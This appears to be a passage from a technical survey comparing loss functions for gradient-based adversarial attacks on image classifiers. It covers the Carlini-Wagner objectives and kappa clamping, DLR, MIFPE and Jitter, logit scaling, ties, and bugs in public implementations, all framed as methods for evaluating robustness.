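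The targeted counterparts probably come from replacing p_y with 1 - p_t. This turns f1 into 1 + log(1 - p_t), whose derivative in the target's logit is -p_t, and f5 into -log(2·p_t). This reconstruction is an inference, but it fits Carlini and Wagner's remark that the gradient of f1 is identical to the target's probability. If f1 were simply ordinary targeted cross-entropy with its sign flipped, it would differ from f5 only by a constant, and the two should have scored about the same, which they did not.

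If the reconstruction is right, f5 is ordinary targeted cross-entropy minus log 2. It can also be written in logits:

```
f5 = softplus(log(sum of exp(z_i) over i ≠ t) - z_t) - log 2
```

Targeted cross-entropy is f7 with the largest competing logit replaced by a smoothed maximum, which explains why the two objectives perform so similarly. For random targets, the mean distance for targeted cross-entropy was only 3% above that of the logit margin, so the experiment is poor evidence against it. When Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy the worst performer, they mean f1.

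Fixed-budget attacks give some independent support. In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) found that many of the images that survived a one-step attack on undefended networks had a cross-entropy below 10^-8. They attacked the survivors again, using cross-entropy with the second most likely class as the target. On a CIFAR-10 network with batch normalisation, at an L∞ budget of 4/255, this cut accuracy under PGD from 6.26% to 0.10%. The baseline had as many random starts as the two attacks combined, so extra attempts do not explain the drop.

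The account above does not explain why f1 always succeeds, since it implies that f1 starts with a tiny gradient just as f2, f3 and f4 do. The earlier version of the paper mentions another difference, that f1 has no lower limit. The attack can keep reducing f1 long after the classifier has made an error, which moves the image farther from the original than necessary. The lack of a limit may also be why f1 is so reliable.

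The formulas still cause confusion. In *find bug in paper*, a test for language models on Carlini's website, the model has to identify which of the seven break the stated condition. The answer key lists f1, f3, f4, f5 and f7. It is right about f4 because, with more than two classes, the target can be the most likely class with a probability below one half. But f3 and f7 appear to be correct. Softplus of 0 is log 2, so both are zero at a tie and negative when the target is the most likely class.

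### The finished attack

For their L2 attack, Carlini and Wagner replaced the zero in f6 with an adjustable limit, -κ (kappa):

```
minimise   ||x' - x||² + c · max(L, -κ)      where x' = (tanh(w) + 1) / 2
```

The attack runs as follows:

1. Choose a target class and a starting value for c.
2. Express the image through a new variable w. The tanh function always lies between -1 and 1, so every pixel of x' lies between 0 and 1 whatever value w takes.
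3. Adjust w by gradient descent, using an optimiser called Adam, and keep the closest image that the classifier assigns to the target.
4. If this succeeded, try a smaller c. If it failed, try a larger one.
5. Round each pixel to one of the 256 levels that an image file can store. If the rounding undoes the attack, search nearby levels one pixel at a time.

The change of variable also avoids the zero gradients that clipping can cause. A simpler method lets the stored pixel values go outside the valid range and clips them before they enter the network. Once a value is well above 1, small changes to it have no effect on the clipped image, so its gradient is zero and the attack cannot bring it back. For f6 with random targets, this method gave a mean distance of 4.11, compared with 3.47 for the change of variable. Clipping the stored values after each step gave 3.41, but Carlini and Wagner warn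 that this can interfere with optimisers that use momentum.

Step 4 is a search for the smallest c that works. On MNIST, the attack with f6 rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1. Above 1 it always succeeded, but with larger perturbations. In 70% of cases, the smallest successful c gave a distance within 5% of the best one found, and in 98% it was within 30%. The search takes many gradient steps, which is why *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* (2019) calls the method impractical for adversarial training.

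### Why the loss should go flat

When the target leads by κ, the clamped loss stays at -κ and its gradient is zero. Only the distance term then pulls the image, moving it back towards the original. If the lead drops below κ, the loss becomes active again. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) states that the benefit of the margin loss over cross-entropy is that the attack minimises the distance directly after it succeeds.

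A one-dimensional example shows the clamp's effect. Suppose the target class trails by 2 logits and gains 4 for each unit of distance d, so it draws level at d = 0.5. Without a clamp, the attack minimises d² + c(2 - 4d), which is smallest at d = 2c. The attack then stops exactly at the boundary only if c = 0.25, while c = 1 moves the image to d = 2, four times as far as necessary. With the clamp at κ = 0, every c from 0.25 upwards gives d = 0.5. Real networks are not linear, so the result still depends somewhat on c.

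A larger κ produces a more confident error but requires a larger perturbation. In the same example, κ = 2 doubles the distance from 0.5 to 1. Carlini and Wagner used κ = 0 when they wanted the smallest perturbation and higher values for examples meant to transfer to another model. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that with κ = 0, a further slight change may restore the original prediction. Because κ is measured in logits, the same value is a much weaker requirement for a network with large logits.

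### The clamp inside fixed-budget PGD

In an untargeted attack that maximises the logit margin, the clamp has to limit the loss from above:

```
loss = min((largest z_i among i ≠ y) - z_y, κ)
```

PGD's loss has no distance term to pull the image back after the attack succeeds. Once the wrong class leads by κ, the gradient and the sign step are both zero, so the image stops changing. This is harmless if the evaluator only counts errors, because a larger lead would not change the robust accuracy. However, a very small κ can leave the image so close to the decision boundary that rounding the pixels restores the correct classification. PGD can also do without a clamp, since the budget already limits the perturbation.

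A clamp on the wrong side stops the attack before it starts. These are the results for the running example when PGD maximises four versions of the loss, with R for the runner-up's logit and T for the true class's:

| Loss | Value | Gradient in the logits | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| R - T | -2 | (-1, 1, 0, 0) | Correct |
| min(R - T, 0) | -2 | (-1, 1, 0, 0) | Correct, stops after success |
| T - R | 2 | (1, -1, 0, 0) | Makes the model more confident |
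| max(R - T, 0) | 0 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | Never moves |

The mistake in the last row is easy to make because Carlini and Wagner's formula also contains a max, which is correct there because they minimise. In a routine that maximises, max(R - T, 0) is flat wherever the classifier is right, so PGD stays at its random starting point. The random start may still cause a few errors, and the results then look like those of a weak attack on a robust model.

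A positive κ can hide the mistake. With max(R - T, -10), the running example has a correct gradient at scale 1, where the margin is -2, but a zero gradient at scale 10, where the margin is -20. The attack would work on low-confidence predictions and fail on confident ones, as it does when cross-entropy saturates.

### How public implementations differ

Carlini (2016), in *l2_attack.py*, minimises max(0, L + κ) instead of max(L, -κ). The two differ only by the constant κ, so their gradients are the same. The success test also includes κ, which the code subtracts from the target's logit before checking which class wins. *cw.py*, a PyTorch version, follows the same design. The classification code of Baidu (2019) uses the same loss but leaves κ out of its success test, so with a positive κ it can record a success before the lead reaches κ. *attack cw* adapts the method to L∞ distances. Carlini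 (2016), in *l0_attack.py*, hard-codes the required lead as 0.01. That attack stops once its loss falls below 0.0001, and the extra 0.01 ensures that the target is ahead by then rather than tied.

| Code | Default κ | Values of c tried | Steps for each c | First c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini, L2 | 0 | 9 | 10,000 | 0.001 |
| Carlini, L0 | 0.01, fixed | Doubles until success | 1,000 | 0.001 |
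| *cw.py*, L2 | 0 | 5 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Baidu, L2 and L∞ | 0 | 5 | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| *attack cw*, L∞ | 0 | 5 | 1,000 | 0.01 |

The default κ hardly varies, but the search over c does. Carlini's L2 code, *cw.py* and Baidu's code all multiply c by ten after each failure until the attack succeeds. Nine values starting from 0.001 reach 100,000, while the five in *cw.py* reach only 10. A network with unusually small logits needs a larger c, so the shorter search could fail even though adversarial examples exist. *cw.py* also keeps its perturbation from one value of c to the next, whereas Carlini's L2 code starts again from the original image. A later search in *cw.py* can therefore start from an already misclassified image and count as a success even if its c is too small to have caused the misclassification.

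For classifiers, Baidu's code sets the gradient to zero when the clamped loss reaches zero. For object detectors, it clamps the loss value but leaves the gradient unchanged, so the logged loss looks flat while the attack keeps pushing the image away from the original, as it would without a clamp.

Carlini's L2 code is targeted by default and takes target classes as labels. An evaluator who wants an untargeted attack but forgets to change the setting will supply the true classes instead. In the running example, L is then 4 - 6 = -2, the clamped loss is 0, and the attack immediately counts as successful with no perturbation. Images the classifier already gets wrong have a nonzero gradient, which pushes them towards the correct class. If the evaluator attacks the whole test set, accuracy will be higher after the attack than before it.

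The code can also go wrong when finding the best competing class, because it must first exclude the target class (or the true class, in an untargeted attack). Carlini's code replaces the excluded logit with -10,000, and Baidu's subtracts infinity from it. A helper function in MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.carlini_wagner* subtracts a number that defaults to 1. If the logits are (6, 4, 1, -1) and class 1 should be excluded, the default changes them to (5, 4, 1, -1), so the function returns class 1 as its own competitor. The margin is then 6 - 6 = 0, and its gradient is zero. The function's documentation describes the number as the maximum logit, but subtracting the maximum also fails when all the other logits are negative. For example, subtracting 6 from the first entry of (6, -1, -2, -3) leaves 0, which is still the largest.

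Secondary descriptions of the attack can mislead programmers too. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reverses the inequality in the success condition and describes Z as the softmax, although Carlini and Wagner use Z for the logits. Putting probabilities into the formula turns the logit margin f6 into the probability margin f2, which reached only 44% of random targets. Carlini's L0 code guards against this mistake by stopping with an error if the model's outputs all lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

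## Removing the dependence on the scale of the logits

Multiplying all of a classifier's logits by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, leaves their order unchanged, so the classifier makes the same decisions and has the same adversarial examples. An attack should therefore give the same result before and after either change, but PGD on cross-entropy often gives a different result after rescaling. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) reports that a model's accuracy under PGD changed noticeably when its logits were multiplied by factors from 0.001 to 1,000. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) proves that its attack, FAB, returns the same image after any rescaling or shift. FAB, which is one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, uses the gradients of differences between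 logits.

### Which attacks notice a change of scale

Cross-entropy and the logit margin both depend only on differences between logits, so adding a constant to all the logits affects neither.

With three or more classes, multiplying the logits by a constant affects cross-entropy under any optimiser. Besides its effect on the rounding and underflow described earlier, it changes the relative weights the softmax gives the wrong classes, and therefore the direction of the gradient.

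For the logit margin, only the size of the loss and its gradient changes. This matters in three situations:

- The attack moves by a fixed multiple of the raw gradient.
- The attack adds the loss, times a fixed constant c, to a distance term.
- The loss has a clamp at a fixed κ.

Without a clamp, PGD and APGD with sign steps or L2-normalised steps produce the same images at any scale of the logits. Croce and Hein warn that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask the gradient of the logit margin as well. With sign steps, this would happen only if the logits or gradients overflowed or underflowed, which in single precision takes factors of very roughly 10^38 or 10^-38.

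### The difference-of-logits ratio

Croce and Hein proposed the DLR loss to remove the dependence on scale altogether. It divides the logit margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits:

```
DLR = ((largest z_i among i ≠ y) - z_y) / (z_(1) - z_(3))
```

Here z_(1) is the largest logit and z_(3) is the third largest. The numerator and denominator are both differences, so a constant added to every logit cancels, and a factor multiplying every logit cancels in the division. The loss lies between -1 and 0 when the classifier is right and is positive only when it is wrong.

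To find the gradient of a correctly classified input, write a for the true class's logit, b for the runner-up's and c for the third class's. The quotient rule then gives three nonzero derivatives:

```
DLR = -(a - b) / (a - c)

true class:    -(b - c) / (a - c)²
runner-up:      1 / (a - c)
third class:   -(a - b) / (a - c)²
```

The running example has a = 6, b = 4 and c = 1, so the loss is -2/5 = -0.4 and the gradient is (-0.12, 0.20, -0.08, 0). The gradient's components sum to zero because adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the loss. The dot product of the gradient and the logits is also zero because the loss is scale invariant. Checking these two properties can catch an error in an implementation.

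The next table uses the same pixel as before, which raises the true class's logit at a rate of 3 and the runner-up's at a rate of 1. We assume that the pixel has no effect on the other classes' logits.

| Scale | Logit margin | Its gradient at the pixel | DLR | Its gradient at the pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -2 | -2 | -0.4 | -0.16 |
| 10 | -20 | -20 | -0.4 | -0.16 |
| 100 | -200 | -200 | -0.4 | -0.16 |

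An attack that uses a fixed c therefore needs no adjustment with DLR. The two columns of gradients are equivalent for sign steps because every entry is negative, so each step darkens the pixel by the same amount.

### What the third logit does

If sign steps already ignore a constant rescaling, any difference between DLR and the logit margin on such a model must come from something else. Rearranging the gradient shows what it is. Let s be the lead divided by the gap to the third class, which is 0.4 in the running example:

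```
gradient of DLR = [(1 - s) · gradient of (b - a) + s · gradient of (b - c)] / (a - c)
```

The first term is the gradient of the logit margin. The second raises the runner-up relative to the third class, which does not help overturn the decision. Near the boundary, s is close to 0, so DLR behaves like the logit margin. The second term dominates when the true class is far ahead and the wrong classes are close together. With logits (10, 1, 0, -1), for example, s is 0.9, so the true class's logit has only a tenth of the runner-up's weight. DLR would then brighten the pixel in the table, because 1 - 0.1 × 3 is positive, even though this increases the true class's lead.

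DLR can thus rise while the logit margin falls. Suppose that brightening a pixel in the original running example also lowers the third class's logit at a rate of 3. A change of 0.1 turns the logits (6, 4, 1) into (6.3, 4.1, 0.7). The lead grows from 2 to 2.2, but DLR rises from -0.4 to -0.393 because its denominator grows proportionally more than the lead. This step would be progress for APGD under DLR but a setback under the logit margin, so the choice of loss also affects when APGD halves its step size and which image it restarts from.

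Croce and Hein see the denominator as helpful because it favours points where the top two logits are close together and well above the third, and so favours a change of decision. The gradient is consistent with this, but it also has a drawback, because part of each step goes into separating the runner-up from the third class. Comparisons on defended models are needed to determine which effect matters more.

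Scale invariance can still affect sign steps if the scale varies from image to image. Suppose a network multiplies its logits by a positive factor that depends on the image. The factor doesn't change the network's decisions, but an attacker can raise the logit margin by making the factor smaller. Shrinking all the logits in the running example by 10% raises the margin from -2 to -1.8 without bringing the classifier closer to an error. DLR stays at -0.4, so its gradient does not favor shrinking the logits.

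DLR's fixed range is also useful when the size of the loss matters. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) looks for small perturbations that make the classifier err. Its constraint is DLR with the sign reversed, which is negative only after a misclassification. An augmented Lagrangian method combines this constraint with the objective through a multiplier and a penalty. Rescaling the logits does not change DLR, so it does not change the values that the multiplier and penalty have to balance.

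### Targeted DLR

In the targeted form, the target's logit z_t replaces the runner-up's in the numerator, and the denominator also changes:

```
targeted DLR = (z_t - z_y) / (z_(1) - (z_(3) + z_(4)) / 2)
```

With the old denominator, a target in third place would give (c - a) / (a - c), which is always -1 and has no gradient. Averaging the third and fourth logits avoids this. The denominator for the running example is 6 - (1 - 1)/2 = 6, which gives these values for the three possible targets:

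| Target | Targeted DLR | Gradient in the logits |
|---|---|---|
| Class 2 | -0.333 | (-0.111, 0.167, -0.028, -0.028) |
| Class 3 | -0.833 | (-0.028, 0, 0.097, -0.069) |
| Class 4 | -1.167 | (0.028, 0, -0.097, 0.069) |

In the last row, the true class's component is positive, so the attack would raise the logit that the target's logit is supposed to overtake. Raising the true class's logit from 6 to 7 increases the loss from -7/6 to -8/7, because the denominator grows proportionally more than the gap between the true class and the target. This happens whenever the target's logit is below the average of the third and fourth largest logits. On a ten-class problem, this is initially the case for every target ranked fourth or lower, unless there are ties. The logit margin towards a target avoids this problem, since its gradient is always -1 for the true class and 1 for the target.

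The attack can still succeed, because the same gradient also raises the target above its neighbours, and the sign becomes correct once the target passes the average. An evaluator who tries nine targets also needs only one of them to succeed. But a failed run towards a low-ranked target is weak evidence that the model is robust to attacks towards that target.

### Dividing the logits by a temperature

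A simpler remedy is to keep cross-entropy and divide the logits by a constant temperature before the softmax. The evaluator uses the temperature only to craft the attack and then tests the resulting images on the unmodified model.

Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, applied temperature scaling to networks whose weights are stored with very few bits. These networks had appeared robust because their gradients vanished. Gradient attacks with this scaling achieved near-perfect success rates on them, and also outperformed the original attacks on adversarially trained and ordinary floating-point networks.

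Some models need the opposite adjustment, a temperature below 1, which enlarges the logits. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) examines GAIRAT, a defence that gives training images different weights. The paper's attack multiplies the logits by a constant, and GAIRAT is less robust to it than ordinary PGD had suggested. The paper says that larger constants restore vanished gradients, and cites an experiment in which the share of zero gradients fell as the constant grew. That description matches Croce and Hein's rescaling experiment, but they divided the logits by their constant, so their result shows the benefit of shrinking logits.

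A better explanation for why enlarging the logits can help is that it concentrates the gradient on the runner-up. Yu and Xu provide evidence from a model trained with hypersphere embedding, whose leads are all below about 1, too small for underflow. PGD reduced its accuracy to 61.43% with cross-entropy and to 55.35% with the logit margin. Cross-entropy does worse because, with leads this small, its gradient is spread across many wrong classes.

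A temperature has to be chosen to suit the model. The leads on the Atzmon model are in the thousands and need a large divisor, while the hypersphere model needs a multiplier. A careful evaluator has to run the attack at several values and count an image as robust only if the attack fails at all of them. Even this may overestimate robustness. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) tried multipliers of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 on several defences. Larger multipliers tended to lower the accuracy of GAIRAT and a related defence, MAIL, but did not consistently lower the accuracy of the paper's own method, SOVR. For SOVR on CIFAR-10, AutoAttack still found more adversarial examples than the attack did with any of the multipliers.

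### MIFPE

Yu and Xu avoid the search by choosing a new temperature for every image at every step. Their MIFPE loss, short for "minimise the impact of floating-point errors", is cross-entropy on rescaled logits:

```
Δ     = largest logit - second-largest logit
MIFPE = cross-entropy of (T · z / Δ), with Δ treated as a constant
```

They set T to about 1, so the rescaled lead is always about 1. In the running example, Δ is 2 and the rescaled logits are (3, 2, 0.5, -0.5). Multiplying the original logits by 10 or 100 multiplies Δ by the same factor, so the rescaled logits don't change.

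MIFPE, unlike a fixed temperature, shifts its weight to the runner-up as the attack nears the boundary. The percentages below show the runner-up's share of the weight on wrong classes as the lead in the running example shrinks.

| Logits | Lead | Cross-entropy | Temperature 2 | MIFPE, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 4, 1, -1) | 2 | 95% | 77% | 77% |
| (5.5, 4.5, 1, -1) | 1 | 97% | 81% | 97% |
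| (5.1, 4.9, 1, -1) | 0.2 | 98% | 84% | Almost 100% |

MIFPE therefore starts by raising the logits of several wrong classes and ends up optimizing something close to the logit margin. This could explain its good results without invoking rounding errors.

Yu and Xu compared losses in a 100-step PGD attack with momentum and a decreasing step size. MIFPE gave a lower robust accuracy than cross-entropy, the logit margin and DLR on all 40 models they list. On the 19 CIFAR-10 models with an L∞ budget, its advantage over the best of the other three ranged from 0.01 to 2.18 percentage points, with a median of 0.80. Its robust accuracy on those models was within 0.6 points of the lowest published figures, which came from ensembles that used at least 4,900 iterations. On some MNIST models, it was more than three points above the lowest published figures.

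MIFPE's smallest advantage, 0.01 points, was on the Atzmon model, where cross-entropy underflows. Both MIFPE and the logit margin fix this underflow. MIFPE's larger gains came on models with ordinary logits. The loss mattered more than the optimiser in an ablation whose figures match those for the TRADES model. Switching plain PGD from cross-entropy to MIFPE lowered accuracy from 55.46% to 53.42%, while adding momentum and the step-size schedule to MIFPE lowered it by only another 0.20 points.

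Yu and Xu also argue that MIFPE gains from using every logit, whereas the logit margin and DLR discard most of them. They tested this by rescaling the logits so that all but a chosen number underflowed, and found that PGD became stronger as that number grew. But a logit just above the underflow threshold has a probability near 10^-45, far too small to affect the attack's direction. Keeping more logits above the threshold also shrinks the largest logit's lead, which reduces rounding error in the true class's component of the gradient and gives more weight to classes with logits close to the largest. Either change could explain the improvement.

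T-MIFPE, a follow-up by Yu and colleagues, recalculates T at each step to maximise the scaling factor times 1 - p_y. For the running example this gives T = 1.05, so T = 1 leaves little room for improvement. In their experiments, the gain over MIFPE was mostly 0.2 points or less, and T-MIFPE did slightly worse on two ImageNet models.

MIFPE adds almost nothing to the running time, but the value of the loss no longer measures the attack's progress. When the logits move from (6, 4, 1, -1) to (5.9, 4.1, 1, -1), the attack has advanced because the margin Δ has shrunk from 2 to 1.8. Yet the loss falls from 0.392 to 0.375, because dividing by the smaller Δ pushes the third and fourth logits further below the first. This doesn't affect PGD with a preset step size, which doesn't use the loss value. APGD uses it to set the step size and choose the restart point, so it would be safer to use the logit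 margin for those and MIFPE only for the gradient.

### Jitter

Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, fix the range of the logits instead of the lead. Before an attack succeeds, their Jitter loss is:

```
q      = softmax(α · z / largest |z_i|)
Jitter = || q + random noise - Y ||
```

Y is a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class, and the double bars denote Euclidean length. Dividing by the largest absolute value puts every logit between -1 and 1, and multiplying by α = 10 then widens the range to between -10 and 10. In the running example, the logits become (10, 6.67, 1.67, -1.67). The noise is meant to make the attack explore more of the wrong classes.

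An ablation on a model by Jin and Rinard, whose logits are close to zero, separates the components:

| Loss in APGD | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 52.34% |
| Cross-entropy, rescaled logits | 18.29% |
| Euclidean distance, rescaled logits | 18.13% |
| Euclidean distance, rescaled logits and noise | 7.54% |

Rescaling accounts for 34 of the 45 points, but this was the model on which Jitter gained most. Across all 19 CIFAR-10 models in the study, Jitter reduced accuracy further than cross-entropy, the logit margin and DLR, but its median lead over the best of them was only about half a point. On a model by Ding and colleagues, the noise accounted for more than three points.

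Schwinn and colleagues suggest that small logits weaken an attack because the loss barely changes between steps, but this cannot be the whole explanation for an attack that uses sign steps. A badly chosen constant scale cannot be the whole explanation either, because the logit margin is unaffected by it and still left 47.78% accuracy on the Jin and Rinard model, compared with 21.33% for DLR. A scale that varies with the image would fit these figures, since DLR and Jitter both remove it and the logit margin does not. No experiment in the study isolates this cause, and the losses also differ in other ways.

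The table shows which changes to the logits alter the path of a sign-step attack in exact arithmetic, for three or more classes.

| Loss | Same factor for every image | Factor that varies with the image | Same number added to every logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, any fixed temperature | Yes | Yes | No |
| Logit margin | No | Yes | No |
| DLR | No | No | No |
| MIFPE | No | Yes | No |
| Jitter | No | No | Yes |

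MIFPE fails to remove a varying factor because it treats Δ as a constant when it computes the gradient. Jitter divides by the largest absolute logit rather than by a difference between logits, so adding the same constant to every logit changes the differences between the rescaled values. In the running example, adding 100 to each logit changes the rescaled values to (10, 9.81, 9.53, 9.34), which reduces the largest value's lead over the second largest from 3.33 to 0.19. Subtracting the mean logit before rescaling would fix this.

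Jitter also has two settings, α and the amount of noise. Schwinn and colleagues found that values of α from 2 to 20 worked about equally well, but they tuned the noise for each model, choosing among five levels on a batch of 100 images. This tuning added only about 1% to the running time, but it gives Jitter a small advantage in the comparison, since the other losses had nothing to tune.

### Classifiers with few classes

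Untargeted DLR needs three logits and targeted DLR needs four. The part of the standard AutoAttack that uses targeted DLR therefore cannot run on a problem with two or three classes.

Changing the denominator does not fix DLR for two classes. A loss that stays the same when both logits are shifted can depend only on the difference between them, and if it also stays the same when they are rescaled, it can depend only on the sign of that difference. It is therefore flat on each side of the boundary, like the classification error. MIFPE avoids this only because it treats Δ as a constant. If an implementation lets the gradient pass through Δ, the two-class gradient is exactly zero.

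Scale invariance is also less necessary with two classes. With only one wrong class, the softmax has no weights to redistribute, so cross-entropy and the logit margin have gradients in the same direction in exact arithmetic. The logit margin keeps that direction when cross-entropy underflows.

Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) encountered this situation in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, which studies classifiers that decide whether a voter has marked a bubble on a ballot. They considered an attacker who prints ballots with bubbles that look empty but register as marked. They trained six models, from a linear support vector machine with about 2,000 parameters to vision transformers with more than 50 million, on two versions of the data. Gray-B contains only blank and filled bubbles, while Gray-C adds ambiguous marks.

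Some of the models' gradients were zero even though none of the models had a defence. The researchers ran PGD on 500 marked and 500 blank bubbles. For a ResNet-20 (a convolutional network) trained on Gray-B, the gradient was zero at the first step for all 1,000. For a smaller convolutional network, it was zero for all 500 marked bubbles and none of the blank ones. For the support vector machine, it was never zero.

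They traced the failure to the softmax by working through two similar-looking marks by hand. One had logits of 49.2 and -48.6 and gave a zero gradient, while the other had 18.5 and -18.1 and did not. The gap of 97.8 between the first pair of logits gives the lower-scoring class a probability of about 3 × 10^-43. Single precision can store that number to a few digits, so the software or hardware probably rounds such tiny values to zero.

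Mahmood and colleagues then kept only DLR's numerator, which is the logit margin. They ran APGD with both losses at budgets from 4/255 to 255/255. The largest budget lets the attacker replace the image entirely, so any accuracy above zero must be a failure of the attack. The figures are robust accuracy on 1,000 bubbles:

| Model and training data | Loss | 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
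| ResNet-20, Gray-C | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| ResNet-20, Gray-C | Logit margin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, Gray-B | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-20, Gray-B | Logit margin | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Support vector machine, Gray-B | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 13.8% | 0% |
| Support vector machine, Gray-B | Logit margin | 100% | 100% | 13.8% | 0% |

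Cross-entropy and the logit margin agreed on the support vector machine, as they should when there is only one wrong class. That model never gave a zero gradient. The two losses also gave nearly identical results on CaiT, a transformer. On ResNet-20, which fails at 4/255, cross-entropy made the model look moderately robust at every budget. Attacks using the logit margin reduced accuracy to 0% at the largest budget on every model.

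Mahmood and colleagues note that the attack worked as expected even without the denominator meant to prevent gradient masking, which is unsurprising because an L∞ attack with sign steps does not need it. They also report zero gradients in classifiers without a defence. Lee and Chandrakasan had already described a closely related failure on undefended networks in 2020, although Mahmood and colleagues believe their own observation was the first.

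## Gradients at ties and after the true class has lost first place

The logit margin and DLR both depend on the order of the logits. When two logits are equal, several gradients can be valid, and the software library determines which one the attack follows. Once the true class has lost first place, the losses no longer push the logits in similar directions, and some stop pushing them. Values and gradients here without a named source are derived from the loss formulas.

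Exact ties are rare in single precision, where neighbouring numbers between 4 and 8 are about 0.0000005 apart. In half precision those numbers are 0.004 apart, so ties are much more common. A classifier that outputs vote counts or rounded scores also produces ties easily.

### The true class tied with the runner-up

Suppose that an attack on the running example has reached the logits (5, 5, 1, -1). Without a clamp, the three main losses still have useful gradients:

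| Loss | Value | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 0 | (-1, 1, 0, 0) |
| DLR | 0 | (-0.25, 0.25, 0, 0) |
| Cross-entropy | 0.70 | (-0.505, 0.495, 0.009, 0.001) |

Whether this image counts as an error can depend on the order in which the classes are listed. Most code finds the predicted class with an argmax function, which returns the position of the largest logit. According to PyTorch's documentation for *torch.argmax*, a tie goes to the first position, so the classifier is right only if the true class is listed before the class it ties with. Papers also treat ties differently. Ding and colleagues count a margin of exactly zero as a misclassification, while *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* counts it as correct. An evaluator can remove the dependence on class order by counting an image as correct only if its margin is strictly positive.

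At a tie, the clamped loss with κ = 0 is exactly at its cut-off. If its gradient there is zero, the attack stops on an image that argmax may still classify correctly. This is a real risk in the smallest-perturbation form of the problem, since every sufficiently large c led to an exact tie in the earlier one-dimensional example.

The gradient at the cut-off depends on which function implements the clamp. The forum thread *Gradient of `maximum` and `minimum` functions* reports that PyTorch's two-argument maximum and minimum give a gradient of 0.5 when their inputs are equal. PyTorch treats the constant as a second input, so half the gradient goes to the constant and has no effect. The attack still receives (-0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), and a sign step is unchanged.

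A clamp built from ReLU, the function max(0, x), probably has zero gradient at a tie. In *What is the gradient of relu(x) = max(0, x)*, a user who read PyTorch's source code concluded that the gradient is 0 at x = 0. *Moves clamp from autodiff cpp to symbolic script* describes a change to PyTorch's clamp function that lets values exactly on the boundary receive a gradient, which the earlier implementation had set to zero. Implementations that compute the same loss value can therefore have a zero, half or full gradient at a tie.

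A small positive κ makes these differences harmless. With κ = 0.01, the loss is min(R - T, 0.01), where R is the runner-up's logit and T is the true class's. At a tie, the loss is 0.01 below its cut-off, so it still has its full gradient. It becomes flat only once the wrong class leads by 0.01, when there is no longer a tie.

The fixed 0.01 in Carlini's L0 code serves this purpose. Without it, the code's success test would accept an image on which the target still trailed by 0.00009. The extra perturbation is small; in the one-dimensional example, κ = 0.01 increases the distance from 0.5 to 0.5025.

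### Two wrong classes tied for second place

With the logits (6, 4, 4, -1), classes 2 and 3 tie for the largest wrong-class logit, and raising either one raises that maximum. The logit margin therefore has no unique gradient. Its subgradients are (-1, 1, 0, 0), (-1, 0, 1, 0) and any weighted average of the two.

PyTorch's *torch.amax* documents two different choices. The amax function splits the gradient evenly between equal values. The max function does the same when it reduces a whole array to one number, but along a single dimension it sends the entire gradient to the element whose index it returns. Attack code usually processes many images at once and takes the maximum along the class dimension, so these are the possible results:

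| Method along the class dimension | Gradient at (6, 4, 4, -1) |
|---|---|
| max | (-1, 1, 0, 0) or (-1, 0, 1, 0) |
| amax | (-1, 0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| Log-sum-exp, as in the soft margin | (-1, 0.498, 0.498, 0.003) |

In the thread *Different behaviour when min/max reduce over all vs dim*, the gradient of the minimum of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 was (0.5, 0, 0.5) when taken over the whole array and (1, 0, 0) when taken along a dimension. Python's built-in max also assigned the whole gradient to one of two equal inputs in *Difference between SelectBackward and MaxBackward1*, giving (1, 0), while PyTorch's own max gave (0.5, 0.5).

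PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics* explains the preference for splitting the gradient at ties: for a convex function such as the maximum, the subgradient with the smallest norm gives the direction of steepest descent. But an untargeted attack tries to increase the maximum, so splitting can be a disadvantage.

Suppose brightening a pixel raises class 2's logit at a rate of 1, lowers class 3's at the same rate, and doesn't affect the true class's. Brightening the pixel then puts class 2 ahead among the wrong classes and darkening it puts class 3 ahead, so the margin rises either way. A gradient that follows one class is 1 or -1 at this pixel, so the attack changes the pixel. The split gradient is 0.5 - 0.5 = 0, so the attack leaves the pixel unchanged and misses the gain.

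Splitting the gradient between tied classes works better in Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack, which lowers the largest competing logit. If classes 2 and 3 are tied competitors, a gradient that follows only class 2 darkens the pixel. This lowers class 2's logit but raises class 3's just as fast, so the largest competing logit rises. The split gradient avoids this by leaving the pixel unchanged.

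### When the runner-up changes

The choice of runner-up also matters when logits are nearly equal. If the logits move from (6, 4.01, 4, -1) to (6, 3.99, 4, -1), the margin only changes from -1.99 to -2, but its gradient with respect to the logits jumps from (-1, 1, 0, 0) to (-1, 0, 1, 0) because class 3 has replaced class 2 as the runner-up. The gradient may then change sign at pixels that affect the two classes differently.

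An attack that climbs the margin does not necessarily keep switching back and forth. Assume that every logit is a linear function of the pixels and that no pixel has reached the edge of its range. For each wrong class i, let h_i be the gradient of its logit minus the true class's logit:

```
sign step towards class i:
    class i gains on the true class by      α · (sum of |h_i| over the pixels)
    class j gains on the true class by at most α · (sum of |h_j| over the pixels)
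```

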